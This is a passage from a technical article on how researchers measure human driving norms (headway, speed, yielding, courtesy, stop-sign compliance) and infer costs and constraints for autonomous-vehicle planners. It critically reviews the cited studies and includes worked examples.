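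The researchers then changed the fitting procedure to also minimise the error in s*. Median compliance under the IDM rose to about 90% for the same recorded driving. The fitted acceleration and braking changed most. The "comfortable" deceleration rose to 6 m/s², the highest value the procedure allowed and close to emergency braking. Harder braking shortens s*, so the same gaps now counted as safe.

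The error in the gap even fell slightly, although fitting to the gap alone should give the smallest gap error. The original search must have missed the best fit, which easily happens when many combinations of parameters fit almost equally well.

Adjenughwure and colleagues conclude that drivers overestimate their braking ability or knowingly accept some risk. Their data also fit a simpler explanation, that drivers don't aim for the gap in the IDM formula. Either way, a developer who copies the fitted values into a vehicle also copies the assumption that the vehicle will brake at 6 m/s² when the car ahead slows.

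### Risk level sets

Headway and the IDM consider only the car ahead. Pierson, Schwarting and colleagues, in *Learning Risk Level Set Parameters from Data Sets for Safer Driving*, compute a single score from all surrounding vehicles:

$$H=15\sum_i\frac{\exp\left[-\left(x_i^2/\sigma_{x,i}^2\right)^{1.5}-\left(y_i^2/\sigma_{y,i}^2\right)^{1.5}\right]}{1+\exp(-0.8\,c_i)}$$

The distances to vehicle i along and across the road are xᵢ and yᵢ. Each σ is half the vehicle's size in that direction plus its relative speed, so a fast-approaching vehicle raises the score from further away. The term cᵢ multiplies relative velocity by distance and is positive when the two vehicles are approaching each other. (The paper's general formula has a plus sign in front of 0.8, but its formula for the collision threshold requires the minus.)

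A score below 1 counts as low risk, 1 to 5 as medium and above 5 as high. Pierson and colleagues chose these limits by looking at how drivers in highD and NGSIM behaved, without using crashes. Most ordinary manoeuvres scored between 1 and 5, and higher scores typically came from sudden swerves, tailgating and similar behaviour.

The limits are permissive. If a driver is closing at 10 m/s on a car directly ahead, and both cars are 5 m long, the score stays below 1 until the gap has shrunk to 12 m, 1.2 seconds before impact, and passes 5 at 8 m. If the speeds are equal, the score is almost zero even at a gap of 3 m. Taken literally, the formula therefore misses steady tailgating, which the paper lists among the high-risk behaviours.

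In highD, the average speed was 28 m/s at low risk, 25 m/s at medium risk and 20 m/s at high risk. Many of the high scores came from stop-and-go traffic, where cars are close together and their speeds keep changing, so these averages don't mean that slow driving is dangerous. The average distance to the nearest vehicle fell from 17.7 m at low risk to 8.2 m at medium risk, then only slightly, to 7.4 m, at high risk.

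Pierson and colleagues then simulated a car with a target speed of 30 m/s among cars limited to 25 m/s, and let it enter only areas with a score below 1, 3, 5 or 8. They ran 100 two-minute trials for each score limit at each of six traffic densities. Cars with a higher score limit changed lanes more often and travelled further. With 10 other cars on the road the score limit made no difference, and with 60 it made little, because there was no room to move. The simulation shows that the score limit works as a setting for assertiveness. The reported distances and lane changes don't show how much danger the assertive cars added.

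### Human headways and Waymo's

Hu and colleagues compared human drivers with Waymo's autonomous cars, using a dataset that Waymo first released in 2019. They found 196 cases of a Waymo car following a human driver and 1,032 of one human driver following another. Their lognormal fits imply a median headway of 3.5 seconds for the Waymo cars and 2.7 seconds for human drivers. The Waymo cars also took longer to respond when the car ahead changed its behaviour (2.4 seconds against 1.8) and left a larger gap when stopped.

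The human figure is more than twice the highD mean because almost all of the driving took place on city streets in San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View, with only 3.5% of the segments on freeways. Headways in seconds grow as traffic slows, since drivers leave a few metres even at a standstill. Within each speed range, the Waymo cars kept longer headways than human drivers, but the difference shrank at higher speeds.

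These figures describe software that is at least seven years old, so they are poor evidence of how Waymo's cars drive in 2026. They do show that an autonomous car can be much more cautious than the people around it without significantly changing the headways of the people following it, though people stopped closer to Waymo cars than to human-driven ones.

### Estimating desired speed

A driver stuck behind a lorry at 85 km/h may want to drive at 90 or 150. Her speed is only a lower bound on her desired speed, which statisticians call a censored observation. Averaging all speeds therefore underestimates desired speed. Excluding stuck drivers can also underestimate it, because drivers who want to go fast catch up with others and get stuck more often.

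A better estimate uses both groups. If f is the distribution of desired speeds and F(v) the share of drivers who want to drive at v or slower, the likelihood of the data is

$$L=\prod_{\text{free}} f(v_i)\prod_{\text{stuck}}\left[1-F(v_j)\right]$$

The likelihood L includes, for each free driver, the probability that her desired speed equals her actual speed and, for each driver stuck behind another vehicle, the probability that her desired speed is higher. The team then looks for the distribution of desired speeds that maximizes L.

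This can be done by hand for a few cars. Suppose three drivers have a clear road and travel at 110, 120 and 130 km/h, while two are stuck at 100 and 115 km/h. Each driver starts with a weight of one fifth. The driver stuck at 100 wants to go faster, so her weight is split equally among the four faster drivers, who now have a quarter each. The quarter belonging to the driver stuck at 115 is likewise split between the two drivers faster than her. The final weights are 0.25 at 110 km/h and 0.375 each at 120 and 130, so the mean desired speed is 121 km/h. The plain average of all five speeds is 115, and the average for the three free drivers is 120.

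This method, known as the Kaplan–Meier estimator, assumes that the speed at which a driver gets stuck is unrelated to the speed she wants. This does not fully hold on motorways, because fast drivers choose the fast lane and overtake sooner. The method also needs enough free drivers, which the congested NGSIM freeway data lack.

### The 85th percentile and the Solomon curve

American traffic engineers have long used observed speeds to set speed limits. They measure the speeds of free-flowing vehicles on a road and find the 85th percentile, the speed that 85% of drivers do not exceed. If that speed is 44 mph, the limit becomes 45. The reasoning is that most drivers choose a reasonable speed for the road, so the law should restrain only the fastest few. The method can also lead to repeated increases, because drivers who speed up after the limit rises will raise the 85th percentile in the next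 survey.

The Federal Highway Administration's Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, the national standard for signs and signals, used to recommend speed limits within 5 mph of the 85th percentile. The 2023 edition gives that figure less weight, listing the distribution of speeds as one factor alongside the road's surroundings, pedestrian and cyclist use, and crash history. For urban and suburban main roads, it advises engineers not to set limits from the 85th percentile alone.

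Supporters of the method often cited a study that David Solomon published in 1964. He compared normal traffic speeds with the speeds of more than 10,000 drivers involved in crashes on the same roads. Crash rates were lowest near the median speed and higher for both slower and faster drivers. This U-shaped relationship, known as the Solomon curve, became an argument for driving with the flow of traffic.

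Ezra Hauer offered a theoretical reason for the shape in 1971. If 600 cars an hour travel at 60 mph, each mile of road holds 10 cars. In an hour, 150 cars would overtake a driver going 45 mph, 50 would overtake one going 55 mph, and none would overtake one going 60 mph. If each encounter carries some risk, driving slower or faster than the flow adds risk.

The evidence for the slow side of the U turned out to be weak. A study of an Indiana highway found that 44% of crashes involved turning vehicles, and excluding those crashes greatly flattened the curve. Those drivers were slow because they were turning, not because they preferred a low speed. Researchers at Adelaide University later suggested that both Solomon's crash counts and his traffic counts may have been quite inaccurate at low speeds. In their own study of rural roads in South Australia, the risk of a crash with casualties rose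 more than exponentially above the average speed and was lower at speeds below it.

The Solomon curve compares drivers on the same road with one another, so even if it is correct, it does not show that the typical speed is safe or what would happen if everyone slowed down. Similarly, if most drivers keep a following distance of 1.2 seconds, a vehicle that does the same will fit in, but this does not show how many crashes that distance prevents.

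### Mean, percentile or full distribution

A developer still has to choose which number to treat as the norm. The NGSIM study chose the peak of its fitted headway curve. The curve was part of the reward for the study's driving software, so the reward for headway was highest at 1.26 seconds. At 10 m/s, that leaves less than 8 m between two cars that are each 5 m long.

The mean headway of 1.68 seconds is more cautious, and about 59% of the headways on the fitted curve are shorter. When drivers fall into two groups, as with the peaks at 0.8 and 1.8 seconds, the mean can lie between the groups and match few real drivers. A vehicle set to the 85th percentile would keep a headway of 2.4 seconds. Most drivers would consider that gap big enough to move into, and the vehicle would have to drop back each time one did.

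Using the full distribution means drawing a new headway for each trip or each lead vehicle. This suits simulated traffic, because a vehicle under test should meet tailgaters as often as it would on the road. If the vehicle itself chose headways this way, it would follow at less than 0.75 seconds about one time in twenty, because some people do.

Developers can learn more from headway data by separating differences between drivers from variation within each driver. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) reports an average highway headway of 1.42 seconds across drivers. It also reports the 2.5th percentile of each driver's own headways, which is typically 0.44 seconds. A vehicle could aim for a headway of about 1.42 seconds and use the 0.44-second figure to predict how closely an ordinary driver will sometimes follow it.

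Also, a high percentile is cautious for headway but bold for speed. A developer who picked the 85th percentile for both would build a vehicle that leaves more room and drives faster than most drivers do.

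## Measuring who yields to whom

Headway and speed follow directly from vehicle positions. Yielding is harder to measure because it involves two people and depends on what one of them would have done if the other had not been there. A driver who slows at a junction may be yielding, hesitating, obeying a sign or taking a bend carefully, and all four can look alike in a trajectory table.

### Slowing down with nobody in the way

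*Naturalistic Yielding Behavior of Drivers at an Unsignalized Intersection* (Gankhuyag and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) measures how much drivers slow when they have nobody to yield to. It uses about four hours of inD drone recordings from a junction in Aachen with a zebra crossing but no traffic lights, and compares 211 cars that met nobody with 63 that yielded to pedestrians and 9 that yielded to cyclists.

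| Average | Nobody there | Pedestrian | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed when braking began | 8.5 m/s | 8.0 m/s | 6.4 m/s |
| Lowest speed before the crossing | 5.3 m/s | 1.3 m/s | 2.2 m/s |
| Deceleration | 0.75 m/s² | 0.88 m/s² | 0.48 m/s² |
| Time spent slowing | 4.6 s | 7.2 s | 8.0 s |

Drivers slowed by more than a third even when the crossing was empty. They braked almost as hard as drivers who were yielding to a pedestrian, so software that detected yielding from braking alone would produce many false positives. A driver's lowest speed separates the two groups much better.

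The researchers used survival analysis, a set of methods for studying the time until an event happens, to measure how long drivers took to slow to their lowest speed. After 6 seconds, about 65% of the drivers who yielded to pedestrians were still slowing, compared with fewer than 15% of those who met nobody.

They also fitted a regression for the logarithm of this time. The coefficient for pedestrians is −0.15, which means that drivers spent 14% less time slowing when a pedestrian was there (e^−0.15 = 0.86). They interpret it the other way round, as 5.2 seconds with a pedestrian and 4.5 without. The negative sign is plausible because the model also holds the lowest speed constant, and drivers yielded mainly by dropping to a very low speed, so the model removes most of the effect. The raw averages are a better measure of the effect. Nine cases with cyclists are too few to support a conclusion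 (p = 0.98).

The researchers selected the 63 drivers in the pedestrian group because they had all yielded, so the study describes how drivers yield at this crossing but not how often.

### A rule for detecting yields

Finding yields in thousands of recordings requires an explicit rule. Gopinath, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Retrieval-based Priors for Adaptive Computational Teaching in Driving*, wrote one to collect examples from the Waymo Open Motion data for software that coaches drivers. The rule takes each ordered pair of vehicles in a scene of about nine seconds and tests whether vehicle *i* yielded to vehicle *j*:

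1. The paths must overlap. The software draws a band extending 0.5 m to either side of each path, and both vehicles must have a recorded position inside the area where the bands cross.
2. Vehicle *j* must reach this area first.
3. Vehicle *i* must have its lowest speed before it enters the area.
4. Both vehicles must travel more than 5 m before they reach the area.
5. Vehicle *i* must enter within a set time after *j*. The paper does not state the limit, but it must be above 4 seconds, because some of the yields it reports have longer gaps.
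6. Vehicle *j* must start more than 5 m from the path that *i* takes to the area. This excludes most cars that were simply ahead in the same lane.

In a hypothetical example, *j* reaches the shared area 3 seconds into the scene. Vehicle *i* approaches at 8 m/s, slows to its lowest speed of 3 m/s at 4 seconds, and enters at 5.5 seconds. Because *i* is slowest before it enters and the gap between the two arrivals is 2.5 seconds, the pair counts as a yield if it also passes the distance tests.

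Gopinath and colleagues call a yield aggressive if the gap is under 3 seconds and conservative if it is over 4 seconds, provided that it starts within the first 4 seconds of the scene. All other yields are neutral. They found 882 aggressive, 964 conservative and 41,277 neutral yields.

The rule doesn't check for signs or traffic lights, so a driver who waits at a red light and sets off soon after the last crossing car can pass every test. A car that accelerates throughout the scene also passes the speed test, because its lowest speed is in the first frame. If a driver slows for *j*, crosses the shared area and then stops behind a queue, her lowest speed comes too late and the rule doesn't count this as a yield. To study yielding, a team could exclude drivers facing a red light and require the rest to slow more than drivers do at the same place when nobody else is there.

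The rule also can't give a yielding rate, because it finds only yields and not the cases in which a driver could have yielded but didn't. *Scenario Generation in Roundabouts with Adjustable Interaction Intensity* (2026) offers a way to find those cases by comparing the cars' estimated arrival times at the point where the entry lane meets the circulating lane. Each estimate is the remaining distance, minus 2 m for the vehicle's size, divided by the current speed. An entering car 22 m away at 5 m/s would arrive in 4 seconds, and a circulating car 26 m away at 8 m/s would arrive in 3. Because they would arrive only a second apart, one driver or the other may have to adjust.

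Some researchers label yields by who went first. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving*, filtered the NGSIM recordings of US 101 down to 36 lane changes that brought two vehicles into conflict. They labelled 16 as yielding and 20 as passing, based partly on the order of the vehicles and partly on a score for how much a driver values other people's progress:

$$\varphi=\arctan\left(\frac{\text{distance the other vehicle moved}}{\text{distance the driver moved}}\right)$$

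A driver scores 45° when both cars move at the same speed. If the other car moves 1.2 m in a tenth of a second and she moves 1.0 m, her score rises to 50° and she appears more generous, even if she slowed because of a queue. Wang and colleagues report that yielding drivers had more generous scores, but they used the scores to decide who was yielding, so this doesn't confirm that generosity made drivers yield.

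### How often drivers yield to pedestrians

*Identifying Built Environment Factors Influencing Driver Yielding Behavior at Unsignalized Intersections* (Li, Klavins and colleagues, 2023) uses video recorded in the summer of 2021 at 18 Minnesota intersections without traffic lights, for one to two weeks at each. One trained person watched the video and coded each encounter by hand. Drivers yielded in 40% of the 3,314 encounters in which either the driver or the pedestrian gave way.

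That average depends heavily on two busy sites, which supplied 1,480 of the encounters and had yielding rates of 68% and 70%. At the other 16 sites combined, drivers yielded in about 17% of encounters. At two of those sites no driver yielded, though one had only 20 encounters.

Li and colleagues used logistic regression to model how the odds of yielding varied with different conditions. The strongest predictor was the car's speed near the junction. The odds of yielding fell by 21% with each additional mile per hour. Part of this may be reverse causation, since a driver who has decided to yield is already slowing down. Measuring speed farther from the junction, before the driver could have reacted to the pedestrian, would reduce this problem.

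Yielding also seemed to depend on the surroundings. The odds of yielding were about six times as high near restaurants or bars, and about 80% lower near large parking lots. However, these features vary only between sites, so the evidence for them comes from 18 junctions rather than thousands of independent encounters. A street with bars may also have more pedestrians, better crossings and slower traffic. The model classified 88% of the test encounters correctly, but if those encounters came from the same junctions as the training data, this shows little about how well it would do at a new junction.

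The definition of yielding also affects the rate. In Minnesota, a driver who slowed enough to let the pedestrian cross counted as yielding. *Vision based Pedestrian Potential Risk Analysis based on Automated Behavior Feature Extraction* (2021) counted whether cars stopped before the crosswalk, and found that at three school-zone sites half or more of the drivers did not stop while pedestrians were on the road. Some of those drivers may have slowed and let the pedestrians pass. The paper also notes that cars stop near crosswalks to park or to wait for a signal. Counting those stops as yielding would overstate how often drivers yield.

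### Estimating the critical gap

Traffic engineers estimate the critical gap, the shortest gap a driver would accept, because it affects how many cars a roundabout can handle. *Model Calibration and Validation From A Statistical Inference Perspective* (2023) lists it as a main input to capacity models, along with the follow-up headway, the time between two waiting cars that enter through the same gap.

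Let *r* be the largest gap a driver rejected and *a* the gap she accepted. If F(t) is the share of drivers whose critical gap is t or shorter, the probability that hers lies between *r* and *a* is F(a) − F(r). Multiplying over all drivers gives the likelihood:

$$L=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left[F(a_i)-F(r_i)\right]$$

The team then looks for the distribution F that maximizes L. The next table illustrates this with four invented drivers. In this example, critical gaps are assumed to follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 second, and the table compares three possible means.

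| Invented driver | Largest rejected gap | Accepted gap | F(a) − F(r), mean 4.0 s | Mean 4.3 s | Mean 5.0 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 s | 5.0 s | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| B | 4.0 s | 6.0 s | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| C | 2.5 s | 4.5 s | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| D | 3.5 s | 8.0 s | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Product L | | | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The best estimate of the shortest gap a typical driver would accept is about 4.3 seconds. The average accepted gap is longer, at 5.9 seconds, because drivers take whatever suitable gap comes along. Driver D, for example, accepted a gap of 8 seconds but might have accepted one of 4.

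In practice, researchers also estimate the standard deviation, and they usually choose a lognormal curve because a gap can't be negative. Four drivers would be too few to estimate the standard deviation. A critical gap of 4.2 seconds for everyone fits all four perfectly, so the estimate would be zero, meaning that drivers don't differ.

A driver who takes the first gap has rejected nothing, so r is zero. A driver who rejects a 5-second gap and then accepts a 4-second one is a bigger problem, because F(a) − F(r) becomes negative. The method assumes that each driver has one fixed critical gap, and her choices contradict this. *Generalized gap acceptance models for unsignalized intersections* (2018) relaxes the assumption by letting the critical gap depend on the type of driver and on how many attempts she has made, so she can accept shorter gaps as she waits.

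Another approach treats each decision as partly random. In the model used in *Can Global Optimization Strategy Outperform Myopic Strategy for Bayesian Parameter Estimation?* (2020), the probability that a driver accepts a gap d is

$$P(\text{accept})=\Phi\left(\frac{d-T}{\sigma}\right)$$

where T is her critical gap, σ measures how inconsistent she is, and Φ is the cumulative bell curve. With T = 4.3 and σ = 1 second, she would accept 84% of 5.3-second gaps and 16% of 3.3-second gaps. Estimating both values for one person takes many decisions by that person. A driving simulator or an instrumented car can provide them, but drone footage usually can't.

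In congested traffic, the gap a merging driver needs may not exist until another driver creates it. If the driver behind slows down during the merge, the gap is longer at the end than at the start. A critical gap calculated from the later measurement would include room that the driver behind yielded.

### Courtesy at roundabouts

Several researchers have tried to measure courtesy. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, studied 219 pairs of cars at three roundabouts in the INTERACTION dataset, with one car in each pair entering and the other already circulating. They modelled every driver as having a mixture of three motives. The egoistic motive is to make comfortable, safe progress. The courteous motive is to avoid changing what the other driver would have done alone, and the "confident" motive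 is to favour situations in which the other driver's response is easy to predict.

For courtesy, they compare two probability distributions of the other driver's actions, one with the first driver present and one without her:

$$R_{\text{courtesy}}=e^{-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[P(\text{other's actions, alone})\,\|\,P(\text{other's actions, with her present})\right]}$$

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It is zero if she has no influence on the other driver, which gives the maximum score of 1. The software tries many possible mixtures of motives and gives more weight to those that fit her recorded movements. The results show how much of the time each motive dominated for drivers entering the roundabout:

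| Roundabout | Pairs | Egoism | Courtesy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, stop signs | 168 | 27% | 49% | 23% |
| United States, yield signs | 25 | 31% | 31% | 38% |
| Germany, yield signs | 26 | 35% | 14% | 51% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two yield-sign roundabouts to culture. The evidence for this is weak, because the study compares only one roundabout in each country, and the two may differ in size, visibility and traffic. The samples are also small. If 8 of 25 American drivers and 4 of 26 German ones had been courteous, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six.

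Another problem is that the definition of courtesy can include drivers who aren't being considerate. A driver who is ahead and speeds through can count as courteous because she gets out of the way. So can a driver who stops at a stop sign, because she leaves the circulating traffic undisturbed. The 49% at the American roundabout with stop signs may therefore reflect obedience to the signs more than consideration for others.

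### Courtesy on a crowded on-ramp

Wang and colleagues' 2020 study of a Chinese on-ramp has a similar problem. They used the vehicles' positions to label merges courteous or rude. In courteous merges, the merging car travelled 18.4 m between first touching the lane line and being halfway across it, compared with 27.5 m in rude ones. They suggest that courtesy may improve traffic flow. But they counted a merge as rude only if another car overtook during it, and the merging driver has to wait alongside until that car has passed. This definition therefore partly explains the longer distance.

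The speed data show that in the rude merges, the driver behind the overtaking car typically slowed down and left a gap. Most of these merges therefore seem to involve one driver who did not yield and another who did. A team should label each pair of vehicles separately, because a single label for the whole merge hides the second driver's behaviour.

Both kinds of merge also ended with about 5 to 7 m between the merging car and its neighbours. Rude merges happened more often near the end of the ramp, where drivers have less room to wait for a better gap. Some courteous merges ended past that point, on road markings that drivers usually may not cross, so a merge can be courteous by this definition and still break the law. Checking for violations of a zip-merging law would require another label, based on a formal version of that law.

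### What drivers do at stop signs

American law requires a complete stop at a stop sign, whether or not anyone is coming. Barnwal, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Glucose Control, Sleep, Obesity, and Real-World Driver Safety at Stop Intersections*, recorded 32 drivers from around Omaha, Nebraska, in their own cars for four weeks. A reviewer watched the videos and sorted the approaches that no other road user had affected:

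| Behaviour | Approaches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop of at least 2 seconds | 347 | 21% |
| Rolling stop | 1,036 | 62% |
| No slowing | 277 | 17% |

In the 3,004 approaches that the reviewer coded, drivers stopped fully 85% of the time when a crossing vehicle affected them, but only 20% of the time when no crossing vehicle was present. The 85% is somewhat inflated, because stopping for a vehicle is itself a sign that the vehicle affected the driver. Even so, these drivers seem to have treated the stop sign much like a yield sign.

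The figures may not apply to American drivers generally, because the study was about diabetes and 18 of the 32 participants had type 1 diabetes. Two seconds is also a strict definition of a stop, since it excludes a driver who stands still for one second. *Interaction Dataset of Autonomous Vehicles with Traffic Lights and Signs* (2025), which covers automated cars, uses a much looser definition, a speed below 0.5 m/s for a total of half a second. A driver who creeps along at 0.4 m/s for one second would count as stopped under this definition but not under the Omaha one.

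Rolling stops are a regularity among the Omaha drivers, but calling them an implicit rule would also require evidence that other people expect them. Interviews with Tesla users in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) provide a little such evidence. One participant, annoyed that regulators had made Tesla remove rolling stops from its software, said that at a clear junction "almost everyone does rolling stops". Another disliked waiting behind people who sit at stop signs for too long. These are the views of a few people who use driving automation, so they don't establish what most drivers expect.

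Developers can choose not to teach software this habit. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trains driving software to stop with the front bumper 0.5 m before the line. At existing stop signs, it uses the human driver's recorded path as the example to copy only if that driver stopped completely.

### Priority rules and signals of intention

A priority rule determines who should go first. For example, a driver who has a yield sign or arrived later should wait. A signal of intention shows others what a driver is about to do. Creeping forward from a stop line is a common signal, but it can mean either that the driver is about to go or that she is trying to see past a parked van.

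Software that confuses the two could learn that whoever creeps forward has priority. To separate them, a team can first predict who will go first from the signs and the arrival times estimated a few seconds before the conflict. Then, among cases where both drivers were due at about the same time, it can check whether the driver who crept forward went first more often. A driver who moved only after the other had begun to brake was probably accepting an offer to go first.

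In their 2025 lane-change study, Wang and colleagues point out that drivers can announce a merge with an indicator but have no equally clear way to show that they will yield. Other people have to infer it from early braking or a widening gap, which a hesitant driver also produces.

Earlier studies reviewed by Li and colleagues found that drivers yield more often to pedestrians who walk briskly towards the crossing, stand within a foot of the kerb or make a hand gesture. A trajectory dataset may include walking speed and distance from the kerb, but not gestures. If gestures often determine who goes first, a model trained on positions will attribute their effect to something else, such as a small change in speed.

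Eye contact is even harder to record. A camera inside an instrumented car can film where its driver looks, but not whether the other person looked back. Recordings also don't show what each driver expected, so researchers estimate it with a formula. *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2019) models roundabout entries and calculates the probability that the other driver will yield from the difference in the two cars' times to collision. If the times are equal, the probability is 50%, and if the driver's own time is one second shorter, it rises to 73%. The formula is a reasonable guess at what drivers expect, but no driver reported these expectations.

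Trajectories also can't show whether the person who gave way felt forced to. If a driver brakes at 5 m/s² as another car moves in front of her, she probably had little choice. If she brakes gently, she may have been generous, or she may have seen early that the other driver would push in anyway. To tell these apart, researchers would have to ask her, ideally while showing her the recording soon after the drive.

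## Algorithms that infer a rule from behaviour

A vehicle can't drive by a list of averages, such as a typical headway of 1.2 seconds, because they don't determine what to do when two of them conflict. Suppose a car is travelling at its usual speed of 30 m/s with a headway of 1.2 seconds when another car moves into the gap and reduces the headway to 0.6 seconds. The first car can't restore its usual headway without braking below its usual speed. A usable rule has to specify how much speed to give up for an extra half second of headway, or which actions are off limits.

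Inverse reinforcement learning uses recordings of human driving to infer costs that a planner can weigh against each other. Constraint inference uses them to infer limits that the planner must respect, and threshold fitting uses them to estimate the missing number in a rule already written as a formula.

### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring the goals or costs that would make observed behaviour a sensible choice. Many goals fit the same behaviour. Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, notes that even a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal. The maximum-entropy version reduces this problem by assuming that drivers choose cheap trajectories more often than expensive ones, but not always:

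$$P(\tau)=\frac{e^{-C(\tau)}}{\sum_k e^{-C(\tau_k)}},\qquad C(\tau)=\sum_j w_j f_j(\tau)$$

Here τ is a trajectory, and the sum in the denominator covers all trajectories the driver could have taken. The researcher chooses the features f, such as lost speed or hard braking, and the software finds the weights w. This distribution has the highest entropy of all those with the same average feature values, so it adds as few assumptions as possible beyond those averages.

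The recordings are most probable when the features that the model expects equal the ones that people showed. The software approaches that point in small steps:

$$w_j\leftarrow w_j+\eta\left(\mathbb{E}[f_j]-\bar f_j\right)$$

E[f_j] is the expected value of feature j under the current weights, f̄_j is the feature's average in the recordings, and η sets the step size. If the model brakes more than people do, the weight on braking goes up.

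In an invented example, a driver catches up with a lorry while a faster car approaches in the next lane. She can stay behind the lorry and lose 3 m/s, or pull out and force the other car to brake at 2 m/s². In the recordings, 20% of drivers pull out. If the weights on lost speed and forced braking both start at 1, staying has a penalty of 3 and pulling out has a penalty of 2, so the predicted share of drivers who pull out is 73%. That implies an average forced braking of 1.46 m/s², compared with 0.4 in the recordings, and an average speed loss of 0.81 m/s, compared with 2.4. An update with step size η = 0.2 raises the weight on forced braking to 1.21 and lowers the weight on lost speed to 0.68. The predicted share drops to 41%, and further updates bring it to 20%, with a weight of 1.37 on forced braking and 0.45 on lost speed.

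The ratio of these weights means that the driver would give up about 3 m/s to spare someone else 1 m/s² of braking, a trade-off that a table of averages can't show. One situation isn't enough to determine the ratio, though, because weights of 2.19 and 1 also predict 20% but imply that the driver would give up only 2.2 m/s. To narrow this down, the team needs situations with different speed losses and amounts of braking.

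### Human-like driving on a Beijing ring road

*Learning from Naturalistic Driving Data for Human-like Autonomous Highway Driving* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2020) used the same probability formula for a motion planner. The data were 135 lane changes to the left, 135 to the right and 143 stretches of car-following, taken from 13 laps of Beijing's 4th Ring Road. For each one, the planner generates candidate trajectories that end in the current lane or a neighbouring one, and gives each trajectory a cost. The basic features are acceleration and jerk (each measured along and across the road), average speed, and closeness to other cars.

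They did not use the feature-matching update. They argue that matching average features does not guarantee matching trajectories, and that a few observations in crowded traffic don't give reliable averages. If the features covered only comfort and speed, for example, a planner that moved left whenever people moved right could match them perfectly. Xu and colleagues instead chose the weights that minimise the expected distance d between the planner's trajectory and the one the person drove:

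$$\min_w\sum_i\sum_j P(\tau_{ij})\,d(\tau_{ij},\tau_i^{\text{human}})$$

The index i runs over the recorded examples and j over the candidates for each. The distance combines differences in position and speed.

This objective discards the variety in human driving. In the lorry example, a planner that pulls out with probability P has an expected distance of 0.8P·d + 0.2(1 − P)·d, which is lowest at P = 0. The software would therefore learn never to pull out, although one driver in five does. This may be acceptable for a vehicle, which needs only one plan, but simulated traffic built the same way would include no drivers who pull out.

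Xu and colleagues tested the planner on 143 examples in which it could follow, move left or move right. With the basic costs alone, it matched the human driver's choice 70% of the time. It changed lanes too often, including in 31 of the 53 cases where the driver had stayed. Adding costs for the relative speeds of cars in each lane raised agreement to 73%. The best version reached 86% by adding the output of a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, which had learned when people change lanes.

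That last improvement makes the rule harder to interpret, because the random forest predicts that people in similar situations change lanes but not what they gain by it. The other terms are also hard to interpret. Each of the six basic features enters with its first five powers, which makes 30 weights. Nobody can read the penalty for hard braking from its five weights, because they may partly cancel.

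The accuracy also depends on the mix of examples. In another test with 405 stretches of following and 90 lane changes, the planner with the basic costs scored 90% but missed 40% of the lane changes. A planner that never changed lanes would have scored 82%.

### Constraint inference

Constraint inference looks for limits that observed drivers do not cross even when crossing them would benefit them. Such a hard limit allows no exceptions, unlike a penalty, which enough saved time can outweigh. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, also allow for soft limits, which drivers need to respect only on average across trips. For example, a hard limit might be never to come within 20 m of the car ahead, while the soft version might allow an average of one second per trip inside that distance.

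To see that a driver is giving something up, the researcher has to know what she wants. The usual method therefore assumes a known reward, such as reaching the end of the road quickly without a crash, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Train a simulated driver to collect as much reward as possible, with no other limits.
2. Compare its trips with the recorded ones. Raise the penalty on situations that the simulated driver enters and people avoid, and keep it low wherever people went.
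3. Train the simulated driver again under the new penalties, and repeat until it drives like the people in the recordings.

If the simulated driver gains time by following at 5 m and no person does this, then 5 m becomes forbidden.

Gaurav and colleagues applied their version to about 100 highD trajectories. The learned limit requires 60 to 80 m between the centres of the two cars at 20 m/s and 125 to 150 m at 40 m/s, a time gap of 3 to 4 seconds in both cases. Li and Yang's average for highD's inner lane was only 1.19 seconds, so most drivers there would break the learned limit. Measuring between centres doesn't explain the difference, because for two cars of equal length that distance is the same as the distance between front bumpers. A likelier explanation is that 100 trajectories from a single scenario contain few close followers, so the software treated rare behaviour as forbidden. Even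 some of the recorded driving falls inside the forbidden region.

The software also learned from about 1,000 lane changes in the exiD dataset, all with no other vehicle nearby. It inferred that a car far from its target lane has to move towards it. This rule is correct, but it follows from the definition of a lane change and doesn't describe how drivers treat one another.

### The highD speed and distance tasks

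Nobody knows the true limits that drivers in highD observe, so researchers can't check an inferred limit against them. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by setting the limits themselves. They cut highD into 3,041 short scenarios, put a simulated car into the recorded traffic, and trained "expert" software to drive it under a known limit, either a top speed of 40 m/s or a minimum distance of 20 m. They then tested whether four inference methods could recover the limit from the experts' trips. The demonstrations therefore came from software, and only the surrounding traffic was human.

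| Method | Speed limit broken | Reward, speed task | Distance limit broken | Reward, distance task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (GACL) | 14% | −19 | 19% | −17 |
| Classifier (BC2L) | 33% | −0.3 | 33% | 3.8 |
| Maximum entropy (MECL) | 31% | 1.0 | 41% | 2.2 |
| Distribution over limits (VICRL) | 24% | −0.9 | 31% | 4.6 |

The percentages give the share of trips in which the newly trained car broke the true limit, and the reward counts only what the car collected before doing so. GACL has the lowest violation rates, but its rewards are poor because its car left the road far more often than the others. VICRL, Liu and colleagues' own method, learns a probability distribution over possible limits. It offers the best compromise between reward and violations, but its car still broke the speed limit in about one trip in four. Its rewards vary by about 12 points either way, which is large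 compared with the differences between the last three methods' rewards.

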